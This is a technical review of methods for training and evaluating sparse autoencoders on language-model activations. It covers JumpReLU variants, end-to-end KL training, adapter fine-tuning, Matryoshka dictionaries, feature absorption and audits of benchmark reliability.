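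Neither study was suited to detecting the drawbacks of very frequent latents, because both sampled latents from the dictionary at random. When only 0.06% of latents are very frequent, a sample of 1,000, the number scored automatically for each autoencoder, would contain fewer than one on average. But a researcher looking at the latents active on an ordinary sentence will see them constantly. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting scores weighted by frequency. On that measure, their modified penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, but gated autoencoders seemed best at low L0.

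### Later training recipes

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a different recipe that Anthropic uses for JumpReLU. It replaces the L0 penalty with

λ Σ tanh(4 × zᵢ × ‖dᵢ‖)

For a direction of length one, a latent value of 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the penalty and a value of 1 adds 0.999λ. The penalty therefore roughly counts strong latents and barely reduces their values, while still pushing weak latents clearly towards zero. A small extra penalty on inactive latents helps keep them from becoming permanently inactive.

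Conerly and colleagues also use a much wider window. They set ε to 2, after scaling activations to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions. For 2,048 dimensions, this is about 44 times as wide as DeepMind's window on the same scale. They also pass the estimated gradient to all the autoencoder's parameters, not only to the thresholds. The DeepMind team had tried training other parameters this way and found it worked less well. The reason for this disagreement is unclear because the recipes differ in many ways, and Conerly and colleagues say they did not test each choice extensively.

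The main reported benefit of Anthropic's version is easier training. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a later post by an outside researcher, DeepMind's recipe needs about 2 billion tokens, and L0 barely falls for the first billion or more, whatever the value of λ. Anthropic's version responded to λ without such long training. It also worked in toy models, where the original had always failed for the researcher. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it beat BatchTopK at high L0 in tests that predict a known concept from 16 latents. Neither the post nor Anthropic's description reports loss gaps, so they do not show whether the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity improved.

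DeepMind's recipe also worked with different settings in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* uses an initial threshold and window width of 1.0 and adjusts λ automatically to reach a chosen L0. The resulting JumpReLU autoencoders performed well and had few dead latents. JumpReLU is still used for large models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts it for Alibaba's Qwen3, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes newer autoencoders for Gemma 3 that combine it with a Matryoshka loss.

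Yin and colleagues replace the activation function with a learned curve, a ratio of two polynomials. All latents share the curve, so it adds only 20 parameters. They start from a trained autoencoder and fine-tune all parameters on 20.5 million tokens while holding L0 steady. On the ReLU autoencoder in the table above, this cut the loss gap from 0.404 to 0.187. With the activation function fixed, the same fine-tuning reduced it only to 0.358. The learned curve developed a smooth version of JumpReLU's jump at zero, which is good evidence that the jump matters.

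The new curve left the JumpReLU autoencoder's loss gap at 0.116 and lowered its squared error by only 2%. The TopK autoencoder's loss gap fell from 0.125 to 0.105, below JumpReLU's at nearly the same L0. On this small model, about 4% more training and a slightly different activation function were enough to reverse the ranking of the two designs.

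## End-to-end training and short fine-tuning on the model's output

The designs described so far all train the autoencoder to reconstruct activations, but researchers judge it largely by the loss gap. Training it on the model's output is more direct.

### Equal error, different effects

Two reconstructions can have the same error and the same L0 and still preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with a construction in two dimensions. Take two activations, and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Codes A and B each get one latent value wrong:

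| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Total squared error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | | |
| Code A | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Code B | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 1 |

Deshpande compares the codes using linear probes, simple models that predict a target from an activation, with a penalty on large weights. Suppose the target is 1 for activation 1 and 0 for activation 2. At the penalty strength in Deshpande's example, probes fitted to the original activations and to code B both predict 0.5 for activation 1, but a probe fitted to code A predicts 0.69. If the target is 1 for activation 2 instead, only code A preserves the prediction. The construction works for any positive penalty.

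Unlike these probes, the later layers of a language model stay fixed rather than being refitted to the reconstruction. But codes A and B can affect fixed layers differently too. Suppose the later layers use only the second coordinate to choose between two next tokens, and the log-odds of the first token are twice that coordinate. For activation 2, the first token has a probability of 88% in the original model and with code A, but 95% with code B.

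KL divergence puts a number on this change:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is a token's probability in the original model, q is its probability with the autoencoder inserted, and the sum covers every possible next token. For activation 2, the KL divergence is 0 with code A and about 0.04 with code B. If the text followed the original model's probabilities exactly, the average KL divergence would equal the loss gap. Real text follows them only approximately, but an autoencoder that keeps KL divergence low should also keep the loss gap small.

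In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. At every position except the first, they replaced each activation's component along the direction of greatest variance with the component from another text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. Yet an ordinary autoencoder reproduces this component faithfully because the component is large. The ordinary dictionary also had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from this direction, while an autoencoder trained on the model's output had two in the same region.

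### Two end-to-end losses

Braun and colleagues, mostly at Apollo Research, proposed two ways of training on the output in May 2024. The simpler loss replaces reconstruction error with KL divergence and keeps the L1 penalty:

KL + λ‖z‖₁

Each training step runs the original model on a text, then runs it again with the autoencoder inserted. The gradient of the KL divergence between the two output distributions passes back through the later layers to the autoencoder. The language model's weights stay fixed.

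The other loss also compares the activations at later layers:

KL + λ‖z‖₁ + β Σₖ ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖²

The sum runs over the later layers, xₖ is the original activation at layer k, and x̂ₖ is the activation there when the autoencoder is inserted at an earlier layer. I call this the "downstream" loss.

 

Neither loss includes the reconstruction error at the autoencoder's own layer.

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 6, with 46,080 latents and about 410 million training tokens. Three autoencoders with similar loss gaps show the difference in sparsity:

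| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The KL autoencoder needs 40% as many active latents as the ordinary one. At equal L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions have a loss gap less than 45% as large as the ordinary autoencoder's.

The improvement is smaller near the end of the network. These are the loss gaps for autoencoders with roughly similar L0, which stands in brackets:

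| Layer | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

Training on KL divergence cuts the gap by 57% at layers 2 and 6, but by 35% at layer 10, where the autoencoders trained this way are at a slight disadvantage because they have a lower L0.

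End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. At layer 2, it took over 12 hours on one GPU, compared with under 4 for the ordinary autoencoder. The difference was smaller at layer 10, about 10 hours compared with 5, because the gradient has fewer layers to pass through. Braun and colleagues also gave the ordinary autoencoder more compute, through either two-thirds more latents or twice the training data, but neither noticeably improved its trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. Their baseline was the ReLU design with an L1 penalty, so these results don't show how much end-to-end training would improve TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders.

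### A different route to the same output

An autoencoder trained only to match the model's output may match it by making the later layers compute it differently. Its latents would then describe a computation that the original model does not perform.

There is good evidence that this happens with KL divergence alone. At every later layer, the activations were much further from the originals than with an ordinary autoencoder, although the loss gaps were almost equal. The latents also changed a lot when Braun and colleagues retrained with a different random seed, so many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same output.

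Some of the difference comes from length. At layer 10, reconstructions from the KL autoencoder averaged only 15% of the original activation's length, excluding the first token. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each block uses it, so a shorter vector pointing the same way has almost the same immediate effect. Training can therefore shrink every latent to reduce the L1 penalty with little effect on the output. But each later block still adds an output of about the usual size to the shortened vector, which changes the balance between old and new information. Correcting for length greatly improved the match at later layers, but the KL autoencoder still did worse than the ordinary one.

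The downstream loss addresses much of this objection. An autoencoder trained with it has errors at later layers very close to the ordinary autoencoder's, and its latents are similar from one seed to the next. At layer 6, it loses only part of the gain in sparsity. It still reconstructs the activation at its own layer less well, as expected, because the loss does not penalize that error.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) gives a reason for some doubt about both end-to-end versions. It moved GPT-2's activations increasingly far along the direction of each autoencoder's error. For ordinary autoencoders, KL divergence rose much as it did along random directions. For both end-to-end versions, it stayed low at first, then rose steeply past a length of about 50. End-to-end training seems to move errors into directions that have little effect on the model's output until the errors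 become large.

A related worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. The loss gap had served as a check on autoencoders trained on a different objective, but end-to-end training optimises a closely related quantity. Braun and colleagues reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a good reason to include the model's output in the loss, but a weaker defence of using KL divergence alone, because their own KL autoencoders reached a low loss gap with latents that depended on the random seed.

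A lower average KL divergence can also hide damage to a particular ability, although the evidence here comes from autoencoders that were not trained on KL divergence. Deshpande trained three pairs of them on GPT-2 small, adding a loss term to one of each pair to preserve the predictions of refitted probes. The added term reduced the distortion of those predictions by about 11% without increasing reconstruction error, and it lowered the KL divergence on ordinary text by 1% to 2.6%. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

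On an automated interpretability test like the one used for JumpReLU, with about 200 latents per autoencoder, downstream and ordinary latents scored about the same at similar L0. At similar loss gaps, the downstream latents scored higher at layers 2 and 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. The downstream latents seem to draw fewer fine distinctions. At layer 6, the ordinary dictionary had separate latents for the word "by" in phrases like "led by", "issued by" and "killed by", while the downstream latents responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts.

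### Fine-tuning at the end of training

End-to-end training has drawbacks beyond the extra passes through the model. Ordinary training can stop the language model at the layer of interest, save its activations, shuffle them and reuse them for many autoencoders. With a KL loss, the whole model has to run during training. Karvonen (2025) estimates in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that collecting activations for six autoencoders at a middle layer can take up to 48 times as much compute as in ordinary training. The extra passes account for a factor of four, running the model to its end for a factor of two, and the lack of reuse for a factor of six.

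Karvonen's cheaper method trains on reconstruction error as usual, then switches to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

For each batch, α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, and it is treated as a constant when computing gradients. This makes the two terms equal, so the total stays the same size as the squared error alone. Without this scaling, the terms differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer, and the switch would upset the balance with any sparsity penalty.

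This short fine-tuning cut the loss gap by 20–50% on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. (In the invented model used earlier, halving a gap of 0.13 would raise compute recovered from 10% to just under 30%.) The reduction was smaller than on GPT-2, possibly because TopK autoencoders start with less error to correct than ReLU ones.

Karvonen also compared fine-tuning with using the combined loss for the whole of training, on the same 500 million tokens. The Gemma autoencoders had about 65,000 latents, and the results depended on k:

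| k | Fine-tuning compared with the combined loss throughout |
|---|---|
| 20 | Worse, and still improving when training ended |
| 40 | As good or better |
| 80 | As good or better |
| 160 | As good or better, though reconstruction error alone was already about as good as the combined loss throughout |

Fine-tuning took about half as long. On Pythia, Karvonen tested only k = 80, and fine-tuning did slightly better. The failure at k = 20 matters because very sparse autoencoders usually have the largest loss gaps. More tokens or a different learning rate might fix the failure.

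Karvonen attributes the combined loss to Braun and colleagues, but their losses don't include reconstruction error at the autoencoder's own layer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a short fine-tune can replace their version of end-to-end training.

Keeping reconstruction error in the fine-tuning loss doesn't seem to harm the language model's performance. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, the language model's loss was virtually the same, but reconstruction was significantly worse. *ScopeSAE* (2026) preserves more of the original autoencoder by fine-tuning only the decoder, on about 20 million tokens, so the same latents activate with the same values as before.

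A smaller loss gap did not reliably make the latents more useful. Karvonen fine-tuned autoencoders from SAEBench, which also tests them on practical tasks, and the effect depended on the design:

| Design | Improved | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Predicting a concept from single latents; changing one fact about an entity without changing others | Removing a misleading cue from a classifier |
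| TopK | Removing a misleading cue; disrupting one classifier without disrupting others | Changing one fact without changing others; removing unwanted knowledge |

The changes for TopK were small and inconsistent. Autoencoders trained on the combined loss throughout did notably worse on several of these tests than those trained mainly on reconstruction error, despite similar loss gaps. Karvonen suspects that the lack of shuffling is the cause, since neighbouring tokens from one text make each batch less varied. If so, larger batches should help, but raising the batch size from 2 texts to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference. End-to-end latents may also be closer to what the model computes but harder to match to human concepts. The benchmark cannot distinguish this from a loss of quality.

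### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

Instead of changing the autoencoder, one can change the language model around it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* does this with LoRA, a standard method for cheap fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + AB

If W is 2,000 by 2,000, it has 4 million entries. With a rank of 2, A has two columns and B has two rows, so training adjusts only 8,000 new values. The training loss is the KL divergence between the output distributions of the original model and the adapted model with the autoencoder inserted.

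On the JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2, 15 million tokens of this training closed 30–55% of the loss gap. The adapters changed only layers after the autoencoder; adapters on earlier layers could have changed its input activations and therefore its L0. The percentage was higher for sparser autoencoders and larger language models, where the initial gap was larger.

Adaptation was also much faster than end-to-end training. With TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, reaching a loss of 2.57 took about 12 hours with adapters and 243 hours end to end. On Llama-3.2-1B, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss than adaptation, 2.67 compared with 2.70. The end-to-end runs used an untuned learning rate and may not have converged even after more than a week, so better settings could shrink adaptation's speed advantage.

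Adaptation moved the activations after the autoencoder slightly closer to those of the original model, whereas training on KL divergence alone moved them further away. The gains were uneven, and the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. On MMLU, inserting the autoencoder lowered Gemma-2-9B's score from 70.0% to 64.2%, and the adapters raised it only to 65.7%.

The method helps most when several autoencoders are inserted at once. Inserting seven into Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss to 7.83, and adaptation reduced it to 2.78. This could help researchers trace a computation across layers, but only in an altered model. That is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know how the original model works, even if adaptation brings the outputs closer to the original's.

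### Why the gains do not add up

Karvonen found that combining fine-tuning with adapters barely helped close the gap further for a TopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that the two methods correct many of the same errors. In one test, a small linear layer added after the autoencoder gave about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning when used alone, but almost no extra benefit when added after fine-tuning.

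Suppose, for illustration, that the loss gap is 0.100 and fine-tuning reduces it to 0.060. The linear layer alone would achieve 60% of that reduction, leaving a gap of 0.076. If the two corrected separate errors, using both would reduce the gap to 0.036. Karvonen's result corresponds to a gap that stays close to 0.060 when both are used.

The methods therefore seem to correct mostly the same error. Fine-tuning closes 20–50% of the gap and adapting the model closes 30–55%, but researchers can't expect the two together to close most of it. In Karvonen's comparison, fine-tuning the autoencoder did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the later ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoder also leaves the model unchanged, so there is little reason to prefer adapters for a single autoencoder.

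The shared error also appears to be simple. A rank-2 adapter on the autoencoder's weights captured more than half the benefit of fine-tuning all of them. In the encoder, such an adapter's effect on all 65,000 latents depends on only two numbers computed from the activation. In the decoder, all its corrections to the reconstruction lie in the same plane. It cannot repair thousands of latents individually, so much of the correctable error must be common to many of them. Results on Gemma's JumpReLU autoencoders also suggest that the error is simple, since adapting only the next layer gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers.

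This makes it less likely that fine-tuning works by discovering features that reconstruction training missed. The loss gap can fall substantially while most of the dictionary barely changes. The result also means that the remaining half or more of the gap is a different kind of problem, which neither adding more adapters nor briefly changing the loss has solved. Karvonen ran the rank-2 and combination tests only at k = 80, on one layer of one model. At k = 20, where fine-tuning had not converged after 25 million tokens, the correctable error may be less simple.

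## Matryoshka autoencoders

Most of the designs so far are meant to raise fidelity at a given L0, but a better frontier can come with worse latents. In the extreme case, the infinitely wide autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly but explains nothing about them. Training also pushes real dictionaries, which are far smaller, toward overly specific latents, because replacing two general latents with a specific one can lower L0 without reducing fidelity. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced a design that counters this pressure but has slightly lower fidelity.

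### Splitting, absorption and composition

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Each narrow latent is easy to interpret, but if the model uses the general category, the larger dictionary has no latent for it. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which doubling the dictionary size gave a dictionary where only a third of the latents represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as before, but more sparsely.

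Composition merges independent concepts. Suppose a text describes coloured shapes, with ten possible colours and ten possible shapes. Twenty latents, one for each colour and each shape, can represent any coloured shape with two active at a time. If the dictionary instead has a hundred latents, one for each combination such as "red triangle", only one needs to be active. A large enough dictionary can therefore halve L0 here by giving up the separate concepts of colour and shape.

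Absorption leaves the general latent in place but puts holes in it. Suppose the model represents "female name" by the direction (1, 0) and the name Lily in particular by (0, 1). The activation is then (1, 0) for Mary and (1, 1) for Lily. Two dictionaries reconstruct both names perfectly:

| Dictionary | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Active on Mary | Active on Lily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 and 2 |
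| Absorbed | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 2 |

The absorbed dictionary is sparser, so it has a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. An ordinary encoder can produce it by computing latent 1 as the first coordinate minus the second, which gives 1 for Mary and 0 for Lily. Latent 1 therefore represents all female names except Lily. A researcher who uses it to detect or remove female names will miss Lily, and the gap is not visible in the texts that activate the latent most strongly.

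Bussmann and colleagues found this pattern in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had a latent of its own.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and defines several prefixes of increasing length. Each prefix has to reconstruct the activation without the latents that come after it:

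loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the active latents in prefix i, and the last prefix is the whole dictionary. The main version uses BatchTopK to choose the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and adds the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. HierarchicalTopK also uses nested reconstructions, but it ranks the latents by activation size separately for each token. In a Matryoshka autoencoder the order is fixed, so an early latent has to be useful without the later ones on every token where it is active.

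In the example with Mary and Lily, let the prefixes contain one and two latents:

| Dictionary and token | Error, latent 1 only | Error, both latents | Total | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, Mary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate, Lily | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed, Mary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed, Lily | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that each active latent also adds λ to the loss. In an ordinary autoencoder, the Lily token adds 2λ with separate latents and λ with absorption, so absorption gives the lower loss for any positive λ. With the nested loss, the total is 1 + 2λ with separate latents and 2 + λ with absorption, so separate latents give the lower loss when λ is below 1. The sparsity penalty still favors absorption, but the error in the short prefix outweighs it unless the penalty is very strong.

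Short prefixes can also cause a milder distortion. If one female name in ten is Lily, the best single direction for the first prefix alone is about (0.99, 0.11), because tilting towards Lily reduces the error on that name. The full reconstruction pulls the direction back towards (1, 0), but a general latent may still tilt slightly towards its most common special cases.

In practice the trace seems to be small. Bussmann and colleagues built artificial data from a tree of 20 features in which a child feature appears only with its parent. They then trained autoencoders with 20 latents on this data. In the ordinary autoencoder, parent latents switched off when their children were active. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, the parent latents stayed on, and the learned directions matched the true ones with only slight overlaps. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents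 had separate latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a latent that fired on female names without exception.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million training tokens and 65,536 latents. The five prefixes contained 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. To measure absorption, Bussmann and colleagues trained a classifier to read a word's first letter from the activation, found the latents that best matched each letter, and checked how often those latents failed on words that the classifier got right while others supplied the missing information. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

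| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Unexplained variance rises from 28% to 30%, while absorption falls by about 90%. When inserted into the model, the two designs give similar losses at higher L0, but Matryoshka does somewhat worse at low L0. Matryoshka therefore does not narrow the compute gap, and it widens the gap slightly at low L0.

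Matryoshka also did better on tests of how well latents separate concepts. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier learns from biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it does not separate profession from gender. Researchers then set the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and check whether the classifier can tell professors from nurses regardless of gender. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they zero the latents for one category and check that only that category's classifier gets worse. Matryoshka scored best on both. Across 35 tasks in which classifiers had to predict a concept from a single latent, it scored best at low L0 and beat BatchTopK at every L0.

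A further test suggests that Matryoshka latents are less composite than BatchTopK latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller autoencoder to reconstruct each direction in a dictionary from about four shared components. For dictionaries of 36,864 latents, it explained 55% of the variance with BatchTopK and 42% with Matryoshka, so the Matryoshka directions have less in common. On an average token, 22 of this Matryoshka autoencoder's 32 active latents came from its shortest prefix, the first sixteenth of the dictionary.

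Matryoshka autoencoders give up some fidelity to reduce absorption, and how much they give up depends on the number of prefixes in the training loss and the weight each receives. In shorter training runs, giving less weight to the short prefixes brought the language model's loss to the same level as with BatchTopK but made absorption and SCR worse. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten improved absorption slightly but significantly lowered interpretability scores and the loss recovered.

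Training with five prefixes also took about 50% longer, and the other designs did not get extra compute to match. This probably matters little for absorption, because spending the compute on a larger dictionary would tend to increase absorption in the other designs. A more serious limit is that Matryoshka showed no clear advantage on a model trained only on chess, where researchers know the features of the board and can check whether the latents match them. At higher L0 it did slightly worse than the other designs. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so an L0 above 150 uses much of its capacity.

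### The ranking in SAEBench

The SAEBench suite puts these results in a wider comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders and scored them on eight measures, because they regard a good frontier as necessary but not sufficient. For 65,000-latent dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, with L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight:

| Measure | What it tests | Matryoshka best? |
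|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Fidelity of the model's predictions | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description which texts activate a latent | No |
| Unlearning | Removing knowledge of dangerous biology while keeping other knowledge | No |
| Sparse probing | Predicting a concept from one latent | Yes |
| Absorption | Holes in first-letter latents | Yes |
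| RAVEL | Changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing its language | Yes |
| SCR | Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | Yes |
| TPP | Disrupting one classifier without disrupting others | Yes |

In Karvonen and colleagues' curves of loss recovered at matched L0 below 100, the order from best to worst is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. (P-annealing starts with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like a count of active latents.) As a rough guide to the size of the differences, BatchTopK and Matryoshka differ by two percentage points of explained variance at an L0 of 40. Most designs converge at an L0 between 100 and 500, but P-annealing and ReLU stay behind. On absorption and SCR, however, Matryoshka leads by 30–40%.

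The other designs' positions on the sparsity-fidelity frontier also don't predict how they rank on other measures. Gated autoencoders beat P-annealing on loss recovered, but P-annealing consistently has less absorption. ReLU autoencoders are last on the frontier but have the best single-latent probing results of any design when L0 is above 200.

Larger dictionaries make the conflict sharper. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improves loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design, but it also worsens absorption in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka. SCR gets worse with size in most designs but generally improves in Matryoshka. The JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 also get worse on absorption, SCR and TPP as they grow, up to a million latents. Enlarging an ordinary dictionary to close the loss gap is therefore likely to make its concepts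 less cleanly separated.

Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka autoencoders are often no better than other designs, and on Pythia-160M they have no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. That may be right, but then the evidence for Matryoshka's lead comes from only one layer of one language model. The evidence is also not fully independent, since Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both the Matryoshka design and the benchmark.

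### Auditing the benchmark

In May 2026, one of SAEBench's own authors published a critical test of its measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. From the spread, he worked out how far apart two autoencoders must score before a single run of each can separate them:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
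|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, a difference has to be almost as large as the score itself to be distinguishable from random noise. For SCR, it has to be about 18% of the score, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 30–40%.

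More seriously, a higher SCR score may not mean a better autoencoder. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and added a perfect one that contained the true directions. With 10 latents removed, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the trained ones. The rank correlation between SCR and how well an autoencoder's dictionary matched the true features was 0.65 with 10 latents removed, but −0.64 with 500 removed, so better dictionaries tended to score worse there. Even with 10 removed, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the artificial data. The correlation for TPP with 10 removed was about zero.

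SCR and TPP scores can also fall as training continues. With 500 latents removed, both declined on Gemma-2-2B for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. SAEBench's main results come from removing 20 latents, close to the setting where SCR does best, but two of Matryoshka's five leads are still much weaker evidence than they first appeared.

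Probing scores tracked reasonably well how closely an autoencoder matched the true features, and the version with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit. RAVEL gave stable scores, but it needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check it against known features. Chanin did not audit absorption because it measures one particular fault rather than overall quality.

The benchmark is also too coarse for tuning a Matryoshka autoencoder. Chanin trained four variants with different numbers of prefixes, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be confidently distinguished from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including SCR with 10 latents removed, a different variant came first for each of the three training seeds. Reconstruction error separated autoencoders more clearly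 than any other measure, so researchers can measure fidelity precisely but have only rough measures of the quality they hope it indicates.

### Random baselines

A reliable score could still be easy to achieve without learning anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. One version froze the decoder and another froze the encoder. A third let each decoder direction move during training, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The scores come from tests on language-model activations:

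| Measure | Random baseline | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The probing difference of 0.03 is below the 0.035 needed for the original single-latent version in Chanin's audit. RAVEL, which looked dependable in that audit, shows no benefit from full training. These results cover ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders, with TopK in an appendix. The main comparison did not include Matryoshka autoencoders, so their margin over a random baseline is still unknown.

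The third baseline, which did best on reconstruction and interpretability, is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a component learned during training. A latent that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore end with a cosine of 0.6 to it, which may be enough to detect the feature. The comparison shows that high scores do not require accurate directions, but the latents may still be meaningful.

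Karvonen and colleagues had used a different control, training TopK autoencoders on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The autoencoders for the real model did much better on probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. Even without an autoencoder, classifiers reached 94% accuracy on the real model's activations and 84% on the random one's, so part of the difference comes from the models themselves. Automated interpretability was poor at distinguishing meaningful results from random ones in both studies, so designers should be careful about relying on it to show that a better frontier came without drawbacks.

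Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test with known features, this time including Matryoshka. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, every design explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. Matryoshka found slightly more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent.

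This is good evidence that a dictionary can be wrong even when explained variance is high, but it is a weak test of Matryoshka autoencoders. The features were independent, with no parent-child relationships, so absorption could not occur. The data were also unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one per five dimensions. An L0 of 40 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions is about one per 58.

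### When L0 is too low

Sparsity can also damage latents when neither feature implies the other. It is enough that they are correlated and that the autoencoder has too few active latents to represent both. Take two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three equally common tokens: one with only the first feature, one with only the second, and one with both. The average number of active features is 4/3, but suppose a TopK autoencoder may use only one latent per token:

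| Token | Error with the correct directions | Error with (1, 0) and (0.53, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.28 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1 | 0.38 |

The second dictionary mixes part of the first feature into the second feature, which removes more than 60% of the error. Anyone comparing sparsity-fidelity frontiers would prefer it to the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect at a larger scale. They generated data from 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary at the same L0. They also proved that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training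 moves away from it regardless of the starting point.

Negative correlations cause mixing too. For example, a latent for French poetry may acquire a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. An L0 that was too high also produced some mixed latents, but many stayed correct. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it to 11 during training gave the right features, whereas starting too low and raising it left many latents wrong.

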